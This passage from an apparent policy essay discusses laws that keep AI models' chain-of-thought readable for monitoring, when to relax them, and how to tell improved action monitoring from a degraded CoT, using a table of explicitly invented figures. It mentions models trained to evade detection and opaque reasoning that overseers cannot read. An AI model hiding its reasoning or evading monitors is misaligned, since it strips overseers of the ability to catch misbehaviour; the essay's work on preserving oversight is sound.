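Disclosure is very unlikely to reach this point because it costs so little. A strict cap or ban might reach it quickly if latent reasoning made models much cheaper to run.

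The signs would be fairly visible. Domestic developers might move their largest training runs abroad, customers might switch to foreign models that would be illegal to build at home, or government agencies might ask for exemptions. Regulators can also calculate the depth of foreign open-weight models from their published designs. They would know much less about closed foreign models, and nothing about those that a foreign company or government used only internally.

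A large country can delay the problem by applying its rule to all AI sold within its borders. Foreign developers would then have to comply or give up those customers, so domestic companies would lose less business to them. But this wouldn't help domestic companies compete in other markets, or stop a foreign government from using an opaque model for its own research.

Beyond that point, the government has to relax the rule or get other countries to adopt a compatible one. It should start negotiating well before then, because an agreement could take years and other governments would want evidence that the measurements work. A domestic law would provide some of that evidence if it had already produced several years of independently checked depth figures.

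If the cost rose above $13 billion, even an agreement that everyone obeyed would not be worth having, because the money would do more good if developers spent it on other safeguards. That limit would rise over time, because the benefit to society should grow as models become capable of more damage.

### When to relax or drop the law

The clearest reason to relax a restriction would be a working replacement for CoT monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for readable designs would also end at that point. Independent testers should compare the new method with CoT monitoring on the same cases, including cases with models trained to evade detection. The new method should also have worked on at least two generations of models, since a method that works on one may fail on the next.

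A restriction could also stay in force after it stopped being useful, if reading the CoT no longer added much to monitoring actions. Davies and Bearman recommend reconsidering the priority given to the CoT in that case. They note that it could happen because action monitoring has improved or because the CoT has become too poor to help. The invented figures below show why a regulator has to know which of these has happened.

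| | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and CoT | Gain from the CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law passes | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Later, with better monitoring of actions | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| Later, with a less informative CoT | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

If the gain from monitoring the CoT shrinks because monitoring of actions has improved, overseers still catch nearly everything and the legislature can safely lift the restriction. If it shrinks because the CoT has become less informative, overseers miss almost four times as much as before. A law that expired whenever the gain fell below a fixed number would treat both cases alike, and in the second case it would free developers from the rule just as their models became dangerous to leave unmonitored. The two changes can also happen together, as they did with Astra.

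Once readable reasoning has failed and nothing has replaced it, a rule that preserves it no longer serves much purpose. The legislature should then require developers, before they train or use a more capable model, to show that they can detect serious misbehaviour by some other means. Mowshowitz would go further and halt the development of larger models that nobody can monitor. He doesn't think it is time to do so yet, but he thinks the loss of effective monitoring, combined with continued rapid progress and alignment problems like those of 2026, would be enough reason to pause.

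A legislature should also drop a restriction if the disclosed figures show that it costs far more than expected and prevents very little. It can do this in stages, first raising the depth limit, then replacing it with a safety case, and finally requiring only reports. The reporting duty should last longest, because regulators would need the reports to notice if the replacement for CoT monitoring began to fail.
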